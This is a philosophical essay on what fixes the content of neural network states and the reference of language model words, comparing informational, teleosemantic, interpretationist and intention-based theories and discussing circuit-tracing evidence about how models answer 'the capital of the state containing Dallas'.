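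Any standard we choose comes from outside the network. Williams says that success depends on facts outside the model, such as its environment and the tasks people give it. So on his theory, structure only partly determines content, and two identical networks with different training histories could represent different things.

His experiment also can't exclude every rival. It might distinguish capitals from word statistics, but not Paris and Oslo from their permuted counterparts, because any adjustment that brought the activations closer to the real relation between countries and capitals would bring them equally close to its image under the swap. Williams could answer that only the real relation explains why the raters accept "Paris" as the capital of France. That is a good answer, but it relies on the raters using "Paris" to refer to Paris.

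## What outside the machine could fix content

Williams needed tasks and raters as well as structure to determine what a model's states are about. Other philosophers appeal to a state's causes, the selection that shaped it, or the interpretation an ideal observer would choose. The meaning of the words a model prints might also depend on the history of those words and the intentions of the people who build the model, prompt it or read its output. Most of these theories were developed for human or animal minds, and some need changes before they can apply to a network.

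### What brings a state about and what it brings about

Chalmers sorts most theories by two kinds of principle. According to *information* principles, a state represents what it carries information about, which is roughly what it correlates with under the relevant conditions. On this view, some neurons represent edges because they fire when edges are in view. According to *use* principles, content depends on a state's effects rather than its causes, so a state represents something if it leads to processing and behaviour directed at that thing. For example, a system wants an outcome, roughly, when it acts in ways that would produce that outcome if its beliefs were true.

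Suppose a farmer wants a gate to open for her sheep. She trains a small image classifier on photos from a camera above the gate, labelling each "sheep" or "no sheep". All her sheep wear yellow ear tags, and nothing else in the photos is yellow. In the trained network, one unit is active on every photo of a sheep and no others, and its activity opens the gate. One morning the gate opens for a stray dog in a yellow collar.

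The network made a mistake about the dog if the unit means *sheep*, but if it means *something yellow*, the network was right and the farmer has connected the wrong detector to her gate. Training doesn't settle which it means, because the unit correlated perfectly with both. The unit's effect doesn't settle it either, because the gate opens the same way for the dog as for a sheep.

Chalmers reports a widespread view that neither information nor use is enough to fix content. Information works well for perception but less well for concepts such as addition or democracy. Use works better for abstract concepts but often leaves several interpretations open, so theories increasingly appeal to both.

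### The frog and the fly

Philosophers usually illustrate this problem with a frog. In 1959, Jerome Lettvin and colleagues described cells in the frog's retina that respond to small dark objects moving across its view. In a pond, snapping at such objects usually gets the frog a fly, but in a laboratory it will also snap at a moving black dot.

The firing of these cells could mean *fly*, *food*, *small dark moving thing*, or even *moving shadow on the retina*. All four were normally present when the frog's ancestors snapped and ate. Whether the frog is wrong about the dot depends on which meaning we choose.

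Fodor called the part of the problem that concerns mistakes the *disjunction problem*. If a state means whatever causes it, and both flies and dots cause the firing, then the firing means *fly or dot*. Its meaning would include anything else that caused it too, so the frog could never be wrong. *The Concept of Representation in ML* gives the example of a horse triggering, in poor light, the state that dogs usually trigger. It also describes a separate difficulty about distance. A dog reflects light, the light forms an image on the retina, and the image causes the state, so a causal theory has to explain why the state represents the dog and not the light or the image.

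### Correlation and dependence

The philosopher Fred Dretske proposed the best-known informational theory in 1981. He defined a signal as carrying the information that something is *F* only if the probability that it is *F*, given the signal and what the receiver already knows, is exactly 1. In a laboratory full of dots, then, the frog's cells carry no information about flies. The definition also makes false information impossible, so Dretske had to allow for error in another way. He suggested that a state gets its content during a learning period, while a teacher corrects the learner, and keeps that content afterwards, even when it occurs and nothing is *F*.

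This idea fits neural networks unusually well because engineers separate training from use. During training, a unit in the farmer's network came to be active only when a sheep was there, so responding to a dog later would count as an error. But the unit was also active only when something yellow was there. Fodor asked what would have happened if the wrong sort of thing had turned up during the learning period. A dog in a yellow collar would have activated the unit then too, and only by luck did none appear.

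Dretske could answer that the farmer would have labelled that photo "no sheep", and training would have changed the unit. This is a good answer, but it relies on what she was trying to teach as well as on a correlation. Many classifiers also misclassify some of their own training data, so a probability of exactly 1 may never be available.

Fodor's own theory, *asymmetric dependence*, doesn't appeal to a state's history. Roughly, a state means *X* if Xs cause it and anything else that causes it does so only because Xs do. For example, on a dark night you might mistake a cow for a horse. If horses didn't cause your "horse" thoughts, cows wouldn't either, because a cow causes them only by looking like a horse. But if cows stopped causing them, horses still would. Because the dependence runs in only one direction, the thought means *horse*, and you are mistaken when a cow causes it.

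The test gives a different result for the frog. Flies trigger its cells only because they are small, dark and moving. If all flies turned large and white, black dots would still trigger the cells. So the firing means *small dark moving thing*, and Fodor accepted that the frog isn't wrong about the dot. For the same reason, the farmer's unit would mean *something yellow*.

But the unit may then represent yellow pixels rather than yellow things, because yellow things activate it only by producing those pixels. Fodor answers that a capable thinker can detect a horse in many ways, such as by sight, by sound and from what other people say, and that these share no single intermediate pattern. A large model that recognises sheep from behind, in fog and in cartoons might satisfy this condition, but the farmer's classifier doesn't. Critics also ask why cows triggering "horse" depends on horses triggering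 it. If the reason is that we intend to use "horse" for horses, the theory assumes the content it was supposed to explain.

### Functions that come from selection

A heart pumps blood and makes a noise, but its function is to pump, because pumping helped earlier animals with hearts survive. *Teleosemantic* theories extend this idea to representation. As *The Concept of Representation in ML* summarises them, a state represents what it has the function of indicating, or of enabling the system to respond to, and it gets this function from a history of selection. A heart that has stopped still has the function of pumping. Similarly, a state can keep its content when it is wrong, so these theories allow for error.

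The philosophers Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander disagree about what the frog's signal represents. Millikan looks at the parts of the frog that use the signal. Snapping helped the frog's ancestors only when they swallowed something nourishing, so she thinks the firing means roughly *food here now* and the frog is wrong about the dot. Neander looks at the cells that produce the signal. Those cells helped the frog's ancestors by responding to small dark moving things, so she thinks the firing represents such things and the frog is right about the dot. Fodor objected that natural selection can't determine which description is correct, because the small dark moving things in the ancestral pond were the flies, and a frog that caught one also caught the other.

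Millikan and Neander can both reply that selection depends on causes. Swallowing prey helped the frogs survive only because the prey was nourishing. The cells fired because the prey was dark and moving, and they would not have fired at a nourishing thing that was large and still. Both explanations are true, but they describe different steps in one process, and the teleosemanticist has no decisive reason to choose either "nourishing" or "dark and moving" as the content.

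In a network, training takes the place of evolution. The weights feeding the farmer's unit have their values because activity on certain photos reduced the network's error. On a theory like Millikan's, the unit means *sheep*, since opening the gate served its purpose only when a sheep was there, while on a theory like Neander's it means *something yellow*. The unit might also mean *what the farmer labels "sheep"*, a candidate with no counterpart in the frog's case, because the training procedure measured error only against the farmer's labels. If she had always labelled a woolly goat "sheep", training would have favoured opening the gate for the goat.

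Training isn't quite selection, since it adjusts one set of weights step by step rather than selecting among competing sets. Nicholas Shea's version of the theory can accommodate this, because it allows functions to come from learning and design as well as evolution.

The best-known objection is Davidson's Swampman. Lightning strikes a swamp and accidentally produces a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of a man. The duplicate behaves just as he would, but it has no history of selection, so on the classical theory its states represent nothing. The corresponding case for a network is a file of random numbers that happens to match the farmer's trained weights. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* accepts this conclusion for language models, holding that an accidental duplicate that nobody had trained on human writing would not be telling anyone truths, even if it printed the same sentences.

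The problem is less serious for networks than for people, because somebody would soon give the file a history. If the farmer installed it, tested it, and kept it because it opened the gate for sheep, she would have selected it for doing that. Engineers do something similar when they train several networks and keep the best.

### The best interpretation

In 1974, David Lewis asked how we could work out what a man called Karl believes, what he desires and what his words mean, given all the physical facts about him. Davidson's version allowed the interpreter only the facts about behaviour. Chalmers proposes a version for AI systems, in which the interpreter starts from the computational facts and the relevant facts about the environment, and looks for the beliefs and goals that make the most sense of the system as a whole. If this is a theory of what determines content, then a state means whatever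 the best interpretation assigns to it, even if nobody ever works out that interpretation.

*Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* describes one such view, *interpretationism*, which holds that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. A good explanation is easy to use and makes accurate predictions in many different circumstances. Saying that an apple falls because it wants to reach the ground predicts very little, since we have no independent way to tell when an apple wants to fall. Someone who chatted for an hour with ELIZA, a simple conversation program from the 1960s, might have thought it had beliefs. On this view they would have been mistaken, because treating ELIZA as a lookup table explains its failures better.

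An interpreter who only tried to make a system's states true would face the disjunction problem again. The farmer's network is never wrong if its unit means *something yellow*, and in general the widest disjunction gives the fewest errors. So the interpreter also has to consider what would make the behaviour sensible. Opening a gate for sheep rather than for yellow things makes sense only because the farmer wants her sheep to get through. Reading the frog's state as *food* makes its snapping sensible, while reading it as *small dark moving thing* makes the snapping easier to predict. Dennett, an interpretationist, thinks there may be no further fact about which reading is correct.

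### Words that come with a history

The current dispute about whether a language model's words mean anything goes back to a 2020 paper by Bender and Koller. They defined *form* as any observable realisation of language, such as marks or bytes, and *meaning* as the relation between form and something outside language, especially what a speaker intends to communicate. They concluded that a system trained only on form can't learn meaning. Mandelkern and Linzen point out that this is a claim about learning. Their own question is whether a model's words refer to anything, and the answer could be yes even if the model can't learn what those words refer to.

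Externalists hold that a word gets its reference from its history in a community. Mandelkern and Linzen adapt a reply from Kripke to the objection that Luke, who had read only one sentence about Peano, relies on a very thin description, such as "the man whose contemporaries called him 'Peano'". If everyone who knew Peano or Gödel had called both men "Georg Kreisel", and the two had got their present names only later, that description would fit nobody, but Luke would still refer to Peano.

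It is therefore crucial whether a language model belongs to the community. Mandelkern and Linzen claim only a presumption that it does, because models converse in ordinary ways. One objection is that a member of the community has to draw the usual inferences, such as from "this is an elm" to "this is a tree". Mandelkern and Linzen reply that language models are good at learning exactly these connections between words.

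Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, answer that the argument covers only names and words for natural kinds. They think the history of a word like "democracy" or "love" leads back to concepts in people's minds, not to a thing that somebody once named. "Here" and "us" refer only if the speaker is somewhere and belongs to some group. Baggio and Murphy also hold that, strictly speaking, people refer and words don't. But they see a problem with denying reference to models altogether. If "Peano" in a machine-written biography referred to nobody, we couldn't call the biography's claims about him false, except relative to some reader's interpretation.

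They then ask us to imagine a model trained only on pictures of ant trails that happen to spell English sentences. They think this model would obviously have no philosophical significance, however fluent it became. But the example seems to help Mandelkern and Linzen. If the ant-trained model and an ordinary one are equally fluent, and only the ordinary one's words could refer, the obvious explanation is that only the ordinary one learned from words with a history of use.

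### Whether a word needs a speaker's intention

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Anandi Hattiangadi and Anders Schoubye argue that words mean something only if whoever produces them has the right intentions, and that language models lack them. Suppose Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying mammal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment, so they naturally think she means that kind of bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what Sita said was false. If that judgment is right, her intention settled what "bat" meant, even though her listeners had a better interpretation available.

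Such an intention needn't be a conscious plan. Sita has one concept for the mammals and another for the equipment, and it is enough that the mammal concept led her to speak. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that a language model has nothing similar, because it encodes the letters b-a-t as the same vector whether the text is about the mammals or the equipment.

That is true of the first step but not of the later ones. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer mixes in information from the surrounding words, so "bat" produces different activations in a sentence about caves than in one about cricket. These activations affect what the model prints next, and they could play much the same role as Sita's two concepts. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also argue that any set of vectors has infinitely many possible interpretations. But the same is true of any set of firing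 neurons, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye don't conclude that Sita's words are meaningless.

People who deny that a chatbot's outputs have real meaning still have to explain why the outputs are so useful. One answer is that we pretend a competent speaker produced them, which gives them *ersatz* meaning. If you ask a chatbot whether any mammals can fly and it prints "A bat can", you take "bat" to mean the animal because you can learn something from that reading.

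### Copies and new names

Photocopiers have no intentions, but a photocopied biography of Shakespeare is still about Shakespeare, even if the page blew into a faulty machine by accident. Lederman and Mahowald call the copy's meaning *derivative* because it comes from words that somebody wrote.

They then ask how sentences that nobody has written before could have derivative meaning. A program that picks words at random from its training text copies words that refer. But if it happened to print "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the sentence as a whole would be a fluke, like one the wind had blown into the sand. A modern language model's output, by contrast, is intelligible *because* its training text is, so a model trained on gibberish would print gibberish.

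Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a model responds only to statistics. They imagine a community whose language, English*, has the same grammar as English but whose sentences mean very different things. A model trained on that community's texts would plausibly have the same weights and print the same sentences as one trained on English. However, those sentences would be intelligible to speakers of English*, just as the training texts are. The example changes what the texts mean but not whether they are intelligible, so it doesn't show that the model is insensitive to intelligibility. It does show, as externalists already accept, that the weights don't determine which language the model is printing.

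The comparison with copying is harder to sustain when a model invents a name. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a real historical figure, make up a new name for that person and state some facts about them. It described a "Marion Starlight" who criticised the French monarchy in a famous pamphlet, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but if the model did the task properly, no text in its training data had used it for him. In a harder example, a model draws a new picture with typed characters and names its parts, which didn't exist before the model drew them.

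Lederman and Mahowald consider whose intentions could give such a name its reference:

- *The people who rated the model's answers during training.* But models without this feedback can probably do the task too.
- *The people who created the model.* But two teams could build the same model, one to measure how probable sentences are and the other as a chatbot. It would be odd if only the chatbot's names referred.
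- *The person who wrote the prompt.* But a program that generates random prompts could produce the same one by chance.
- *The reader.* Lederman and Mahowald find this the most promising option, but it makes it hard to explain why a sentence blown into the sand means nothing.

If none of these works, perhaps the model has intentions of its own. Interpretationists could accept this, since they don't require a system to be conscious or to have a particular internal mechanism for each belief. A simpler explanation may be that "Marion Starlight" gets its reference from the words around it. The phrase "Committee of Public Safety" has a long history, and together with the other descriptions it picks out Robespierre, so the name could refer to him if a text can introduce a name by describing its bearer. An opponent would answer that someone has to *mean* to introduce the name, which brings back the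 dispute about intentions.

*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* argues that the intentions of a system's creators can fix what its words refer to. In one example, a father and son, both called Samuel, share an email account, and the bank's computer sends a message to "SAMUEL" about buying a car. The name refers to one of them even though no employee had either in mind, because the general intentions of the bank's staff and programmers are enough to fix the reference. Similarly, a thermostat can display a true statement about the temperature without having any intentions, because its makers designed it to do so. On this view, a language model's sentences can be true or false because its designers built it to give true and relevant answers.

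The essay rejects the philosopher Steffen Koch's proposal that a model's names inherit their reference from the training text, much as people pass names along in conversation. It objects that the text serves only as data about sequences of words. Someone who counts how often "and" occurs in philosophy books isn't borrowing any philosopher's words. But a photocopier doesn't treat a page as sentences either, and the words on its copies still refer. The designers' intentions also seem too general to determine what a name refers to on their own. They might explain why "Odile Marsh" refers to somebody, but explaining *which* woman it refers to would also require something about the readers or texts the designers had in mind.

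### Removing what is only human

Cappelen and Dever think philosophers have built their theories of content too closely around human beings. For example, an externalist might say that your visual experience represents a snake because your species evolved among dangerous snakes. No such explanation is available for a network. To explain how a network could have content, Cappelen and Dever propose to take a theory that works for people, remove the features that merely reflect what people happen to be like, and apply the more general pattern that remains to networks. They call this *anthropocentric abstraction*.

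One principle for names, which Hattiangadi and Schoubye quote in order to criticise, is that a system can denote an object if that object is the dominant causal source of a set of information in its training data. The principle doesn't mention intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a model has only one vector for "Muhammad". If a famous boxer is the main source of the information behind that vector, a credit report for any applicant named Muhammad would be about the boxer. This is a serious problem if each *name* has only one source. But the principle applies to sets of information, and a model whose later layers distinguish the boxer from the applicant could have a separate set for each.

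One can generalise a human theory in many ways, so Cappelen and Dever also need a test for which version is right. They suggest choosing interpretations that maximise the knowledge of the *interpreter*. They explain in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* that AI systems may have less knowledge of their own and serve more as tools for expanding ours. For example, the bank can learn something about whether Lucie will repay a loan if it reads SmartCredit's 550 as a credit score, but it learns nothing if it reads the number as a verdict on her taste in films.

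This test handles the sentence in the sand, because nobody can gain knowledge from writing that the wind produced at random. Lederman and Mahowald reply with another frog. Suppose a species of frog evolved to croak only on nights before rain, with a croak that sounded like the English word "rain". A listener could learn about the weather from it, but the frog wouldn't be speaking English. Cappelen and Dever could answer that their test is meant to choose among *theories* of content, and the theory it selects might still require a history of use that connects a sound with the English word. The croak has no such history, so the theory might count it as a sign of rain but not as a word.

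Hattiangadi and Schoubye raise a more basic objection. They agree that we should interpret a model's output in whatever way benefits us most, but they regard this as advice about what to pretend. Cappelen and Dever need to show that the most informative interpretation is also *correct*. They have the beginnings of an argument, since they hold that the whole point of content is to relate a system to its environment so the system can carry information about that environment. This won't persuade someone who thinks content exists to express a speaker's thoughts.

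### Contents that no human has

*AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* considers whether networks represent things no human can express, and takes the possibility more seriously than Cappelen and Dever did in their book, where they treated the idea as a temptation. Suppose people in a town are dying younger and nobody knows why. An AI system searches medical records, weather data, traffic records and much else, and finds a factor common to certain hospital patients, a flock of migratory birds and a recent high-pressure system. The factor may be an unknown disease, which we could name, but it might also cut across all our categories, so that no word or phrase of ours matches it.

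Even then we would know that the system sorts things by whether they have the factor. We might not know even that about a system that designs its own maps, if it gradually stops using any conventions we recognise. Familiar words don't guarantee familiar content either, because the sentence "Lucie is high risk" could mean something else when a network prints it.

An ideal interpreter might not be able to help. Translation needs a matching content in the interpreter's own language, and here there is none. The method also starts from the beliefs and desires of the system, which may not have any. Cappelen and Dever suggest two alternatives:

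- *Bridging* means finding a content of ours that corresponds to the alien one without being the same. "Ouch" expresses pain and "I am in pain" reports it, so they differ in content, but someone who had only reports could still make good sense of "ouch".
- *Integration* means acquiring the alien content ourselves. We could introduce a new word, such as "gloobish", and use it for whatever the system puts in its new category, much as most people use "elm" for whatever botanists call an elm.

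Alien content doesn't fit easily with the test of maximising the interpreter's knowledge. If we can't grasp a content, we learn little by assigning it to an output, so the test seems to favour familiar contents whenever one fits reasonably well. Cappelen and Dever could reply that the interpreter might learn the new concept later, and that the test should count the knowledge she would then gain.

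### Grounding vectors

Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière have proposed a theory that combines information with selection and applies to language models. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* describes the 2026 version. They distinguish five things that people call "grounding": a representation's connection to the thing it stands for, to perception and movement, to other words, to the understanding of a conversation partner, and to stored knowledge. Only the first is reference, for which they set two conditions. The model's internal states must stand in suitable causal and informational relations to the world, and a history of selection must have given those states the function of carrying this information. The relations can run through text, so the model doesn't need a camera or a body.

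According to Lederman and Mahowald, an earlier version treated the training stage with human feedback as critical. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, objects that this stage might leave every weight unchanged because nothing needed improving. The model that went through it would then refer, but an identical copy saved beforehand wouldn't. He thinks this leads to absurd results, since engineers constantly copy and back up models.

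Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that selection often preserves things as they are. Modern hearts have the function of pumping partly because natural selection eliminated changes that made hearts worse at it. A model that engineers keep because it passed a test could have a function in the same way. That is a reasonable defence of functions in general, but it still seems odd that a test that didn't change the model should give its words their reference. This seems less odd if ordinary training on text already provides some functions.

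Søgaard thinks different words get their reference in different ways. A model's internal organisation can settle what its colour words refer to, while the reference of names depends on chains of communication. This resembles the common view that information explains the content of perception and use explains the content of abstract thought.

*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* proposes that a word refers through a *referential profile* rather than a single link to a thing. The profile is a structured set of descriptions, memories, inferences, feelings, social uses and ways of correcting mistakes that together converge on something. We take other people to be talking about Paris because they can answer questions about it, accept corrections, and tell the city in France from Paris, Texas. People's dealings with the world leave traces in language, and training turns these traces into numerical relations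 inside the model. The essay concludes that a language model may have a derivative kind of reference, without human perception, memory or understanding.

This helps explain how a model could distinguish two people with the same name. As the essay accepts, the model would still need the externalists' chains of use to tell East's Marsh from West's.

### One unit and one name

The table compares the theories on two cases. One is the farmer's unit, active because of the dog in the yellow collar. The other is the name "Odile Marsh" in the sentence about the lighthouse, which a copy of the network from East printed for a reader in West. Some entries extend a theory beyond the cases its defenders discuss. The theories differ on the unit, but most of those that give the name a definite bearer identify that bearer as East's Marsh.

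| What fixes content | What the farmer's unit means | Whom "Odile Marsh" refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation during learning (Dretske) | *Sheep* and *something yellow* fit equally well | No clear verdict, since texts often contain falsehoods |
| Asymmetric dependence (Fodor) | *Something yellow*, or perhaps *yellow pixels* | East's Marsh, if the name's other causes depend on her |
| Function, judged by what made the state useful (Millikan) | *Sheep* | East's Marsh, if training on texts about her gave the name its function |
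| Function, judged by what triggers the state (Neander) | *Something yellow* | No clear verdict, since the theory is mainly about perception |
| Best interpretation (Lewis, Davidson, Dennett) | *Sheep*, if the farmer's purpose counts | East's Marsh if truth matters most, West's if the conversation does |
| History of the community's use (Mandelkern and Linzen) | No verdict | East's Marsh, if the model belongs to East's community |
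| The producer's own intentions (Hattiangadi and Schoubye) | No verdict | Nobody |
| Copying from meaningful text (Lederman and Mahowald) | No verdict | East's Marsh |
| Designers' intentions (*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*) | *Sheep* | East's Marsh, if they built the model to inform people in East |
| Intentions of the current user | *Sheep* | West's Marsh |
| The interpreter's knowledge (Cappelen and Dever) | *Sheep*, if the unit is usually reliable | East's Marsh, since the sentence is false of West's |
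| Information and selected function (Coelho Mollo and Millière) | *Sheep* or *something yellow*, as for Millikan and Neander | East's Marsh |
| Referential profile (*Beyond Hooking Onto the World*) | No verdict | East's Marsh, but only because of the chain of use |

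## What content explains in a machine's reasoning

Dretske, Millikan and the others disagree about what gives the farmer's unit its content. Whoever is right, the gate opens because the unit is active, and it would still open if the unit meant something else. Dretske illustrated this worry with a soprano who shatters a glass. The words she sings have meaning, but the glass breaks because of the notes' pitch and loudness, and it would break even if the words meant nothing.

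### An argument that content is idle

For a neural network, we can turn the worry into an argument:

1. A network's input, weights and activations are enough to cause each step of its computation.
2. Internal duplicates take the same steps even when the contents of their states differ.
3. So the content of a state makes no difference to what the network does next.
4. To explain why a network produced an answer, we need to mention only what made a difference to its steps.
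5. So content adds nothing to the explanation.

Internalists deny that duplicates differ in content, so they don't have to accept this version. But they face much the same worry, since a chip that multiplies numerals doesn't respond to narrow content either.

Few people would accept that the content of their own beliefs plays no role in what they do. Figdor gives the example of Socrates, who stayed in prison because he believed it would be unjust to break the laws of Athens. If he had believed something else, he might have accepted his friend Crito's escape plan. Common sense treats the content of a belief as relevant to what people do, but the computer model of the mind seems to leave it no role, a conflict Ned Block called a paradox. Interpretability researchers explain language models in the same common-sense way when they write that a model gave an answer because it had first worked out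 something else.

### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, studies such a case. The researchers gave the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it continued with "Austin". A person would probably think of Texas and then of its capital. The model might do something similar, or it might have memorised that sentences like this end in "Austin".

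To find out, Lindsey and colleagues built a second network that approximately reproduces the model's activations, using 30 million features that are easier to interpret than the original neurons. They traced which features raised or lowered which others on this prompt and grouped related features under labels such as "Dallas", "Texas", "capital" and "say Austin". In the resulting diagram, the "Dallas" features activate the "Texas" features, which combine with the "capital" features to produce "Austin".

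The diagram describes the substitute network, so the researchers tested the diagram by changing activations in the original model. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened too, but the features that promote capitals in general hardly changed. They then gave the model the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and found a group of "California" features. When they suppressed "Texas" and activated "California" on the Dallas prompt, the model output "Sacramento".

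They also found direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin", so a shortcut operates alongside the two-step route. They chose their examples from cases where the method worked, which they estimate was about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Work from 2026 has found similar routes in other models. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) traced the Dallas question through the ordinary neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Of 257 important neurons, 23 had especially clear descriptions, and these fell into six groups that matched Anthropic's. The same team then automated the analysis in *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026). In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had a language model label the features of a small Google model, Gemma-2-2B, on 100 questions about the capitals of states and countries. It found a group for the intermediate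 state or country in 97 of them. Suppressing this group made the correct answer less probable, and doubling its activity made that answer more probable. In *MicroLens*, Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) edited activations in a newer model, Gemma-3-4B-it, at particular words of the prompt.

| Model and study | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku (Lindsey and colleagues) | Suppress "Dallas" | Capitals of other states |
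| Claude 3.5 Haiku (Lindsey and colleagues) | Suppress "say a capital" | Words that aren't capitals |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku (Lindsey and colleagues) | Replace "Texas" with "California" | "Sacramento" |
| Llama 3.1 8B (*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*) | Suppress "Texas" | Capitals of other states |
| Llama 3.1 8B (Arora and colleagues) | Set a "Dallas Texas" group to zero | Probability of "Austin" falls from 96.5% to 52.7% |
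| Llama 3.1 8B (Arora and colleagues) | Set a "capital city" group to zero | "Texas" becomes the top answer, at 93.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B (Zahedi and colleagues) | Swap the state at the city's name | The new state's capital in 92% of 40 pairs |
| Gemma 3 4B (Zahedi and colleagues) | Swap the state at the prompt's last word | The new state's capital in at most 8% of pairs |

In the last two rows, "Texas" is readable from Gemma's activations at both places, but the model seems to use it only at the word "Dallas". So two patterns can have the same label, and presumably the same content, even though only one of them leads to the answer. This supports the argument that content is idle, because we can know that a pattern is about Texas without knowing whether it helped produce "Austin".

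Still, the label does identify something that matters at the word "Dallas". When Zahedi and colleagues swapped the *city* there instead of the state, they got the new capital in only 65% of pairs. For cities outside the United States, the evidence is mixed. The capital usually became readable at the last word no later than the country did, which suggests that the model had memorised the pair. But swapping the country at the city's name changed the answer in 98% of cases, so the model may have both a memorised route and one through the country, as Claude does. The study covers only the questions that Gemma answered correctly, 25 of 46 for American cities and 30 of 51 for the others.

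### What "Texas" adds to a number

In Llama, the "Texas" group consists of two neurons, number 10965 in layer 6 and number 3093 in layer 21. We could give a good causal explanation by reporting that neuron 3093 became active and raised the probability of "Austin". If we also call the neuron "Texas", we can make two predictions that its number alone doesn't support. The first is that it will probably respond to Houston and El Paso, and the second is that the model will favour "Houston" if we ask for the state's largest city instead of its capital.

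Arora and colleagues measured how much a label helps. They gave a language model only the label of a group of neurons and asked it to predict how much each word of a prompt contributes to the group's activity, and how much the group raises or lowers the likelihood of each possible next word. They scored the label by the correlation between the predicted and measured values, so a perfect label would score 1. For the "Texas" group, a human expert's labels scored 0.93 on the first task and 0.95 on the second.

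Labels also let us compare models. Neuron 3093 in Llama has no special connection with neuron 3093 in any other model. If we use only numbers, it is hard even to state the finding that Claude and Llama reach "Austin" in a similar way.

But this doesn't show that *reference* to Texas explains anything. Suppose every text on a distant planet matches ours, as in East and West, but "Texas" names a different place there. A network trained on that planet could be identical to Llama, and we could use our label to predict its behaviour equally well, even though its neuron 3093 would be about the other place if externalists are right. The label works because we know what people write when they mention Texas. Replacing "Texas" with "California" would also make both networks print "Sacramento", but that experiment swaps one vehicle for another, so it can't show what would happen if only the content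 changed.

### Stich's science without content

The philosopher Stephen Stich accepted an argument much like this one. In *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science* (1983), he therefore proposed that a science of the mind should describe states by their form and their causal relations to inputs, outputs and one another, without mentioning what they are about. A theory of this kind for the Dallas prompt would state which numbered features raise which others. It would predict "Austin", and "Sacramento" after the swap. It could also classify Claude and Llama as similar by grouping states that respond to the same words and promote the same words.

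One of Stich's arguments was that content is too vague for science. He described an elderly woman, Mrs T, who had lost most of her memory. She still said that President McKinley was assassinated, but she couldn't say whether he was dead. It is hard to decide whether she believed he was assassinated, and Stich thought a science could describe her state without deciding. The "Texas" features that Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude raise a similar question. One of them activates on text about law and government in Texas. It may mean *Texas* or *Texan law*, but the circuit works the same way whichever we choose.

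Stich has a harder time explaining why the model's answer was true. He might say that "the model gave a true answer" is like his example "the robot performed its millionth weld", which combines what a machine does with facts about something else. A theory of how the robot works has to explain the weld, but not why it was the millionth. Similarly, we could explain why the model printed "Austin" by tracing its circuits, and why Austin is the capital of Texas by studying Texan history.

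Two separate explanations seem fine for a single answer, but if a model answers thousands of questions correctly, they make its agreement with the facts look like a huge coincidence. The answers agree with the facts because people who knew the facts wrote much of the training text. An explanation that includes this already connects the model's states to the world.

### Egan's gloss

Egan (1999, *In Defence of Narrow Mindedness*) agrees with Stich that a theory of a mechanism doesn't need content to define the mechanism's states, but she thinks content is useful for other purposes. In her view, a computational theory identifies a mechanism by the mathematical function it computes and the method it uses. Her main example is David Marr's theory of vision, in which certain states represent the depth and orientation of surfaces. Suppose the same mechanism appeared by random mutation in an animal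 whose surroundings were such that those states didn't vary with depth. The mechanism would compute the same function, but its states would not represent depth, and computing the function might not enable the animal to see.

Egan thinks we ascribe content partly to make a formal theory easier to follow and to refer to states that nobody has yet described formally. Most importantly, the questions that prompt a theory are usually about things like seeing depth, so we need content to recognise that the theory has answered them. This is also her reply to Christopher Peacocke, who objected that if computation is non-semantic, it can explain only the non-semantic features of our thoughts. Her 2025 book, *Deflating Mental Representation*, develops the view that content is a *gloss* on the theory.

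This is a good description of how researchers use labels in circuit tracing. The label "Texas" refers to a group of features whose exact function nobody has written down, and we need the label to see that the diagram answers a question about Dallas. Egan can also set aside rival interpretations. The states of a visual system might happen to rise and fall with the stock market, but this doesn't matter to someone who asked about vision, especially if the market has no causal connection to the system.

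However, her view works best when there is a formal theory to add a gloss to. Marr's theory includes fairly compact mathematics, but for the step from "Texas" to "Austin", the only complete mathematical description is the network's own arithmetic, with its billions of weights. Without its labels, the diagram would be a list of numbered connections, which few people would call a theory.

It is also unclear how much of content is gloss. For Egan, a state can represent depth only if it varies with depth in the system's normal surroundings. Whether it varies this way is a fact about the system and its environment, and does not depend on the questions we ask. If this fact helps explain how an animal finds its way around, then content that reports it seems to be part of the explanation.

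### Why the circuit is there

In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske distinguished two kinds of cause. When a room cools, the thermostat turns on the furnace. The drop in temperature is the *triggering cause*, which explains why the furnace comes on at that moment. The electrician's wiring is the *structuring cause*, which explains why a drop in temperature turns on the furnace and not the lights.

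Dretske argued that content helps explain why a system is structured as it is. If an animal learns to respond to a state in a certain way because that state indicated food, then what the state indicated explains why it now causes that response. For the Dallas prompt, the word "Dallas" is a triggering cause and training is the structuring cause. Certain features were active on text about Texas, and training presumably strengthened their connections to "Austin" because that word often came next when the text mentioned the capital.

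This is a good reply to the argument from duplicates. The network on the distant planet takes the same steps as ours, but texts about a different place shaped its connections, so the structuring causes differ. One could object that the two places produced the same weights despite their differences. But if two stones break two identical windows in the same way, the first stone still explains why the first window broke.

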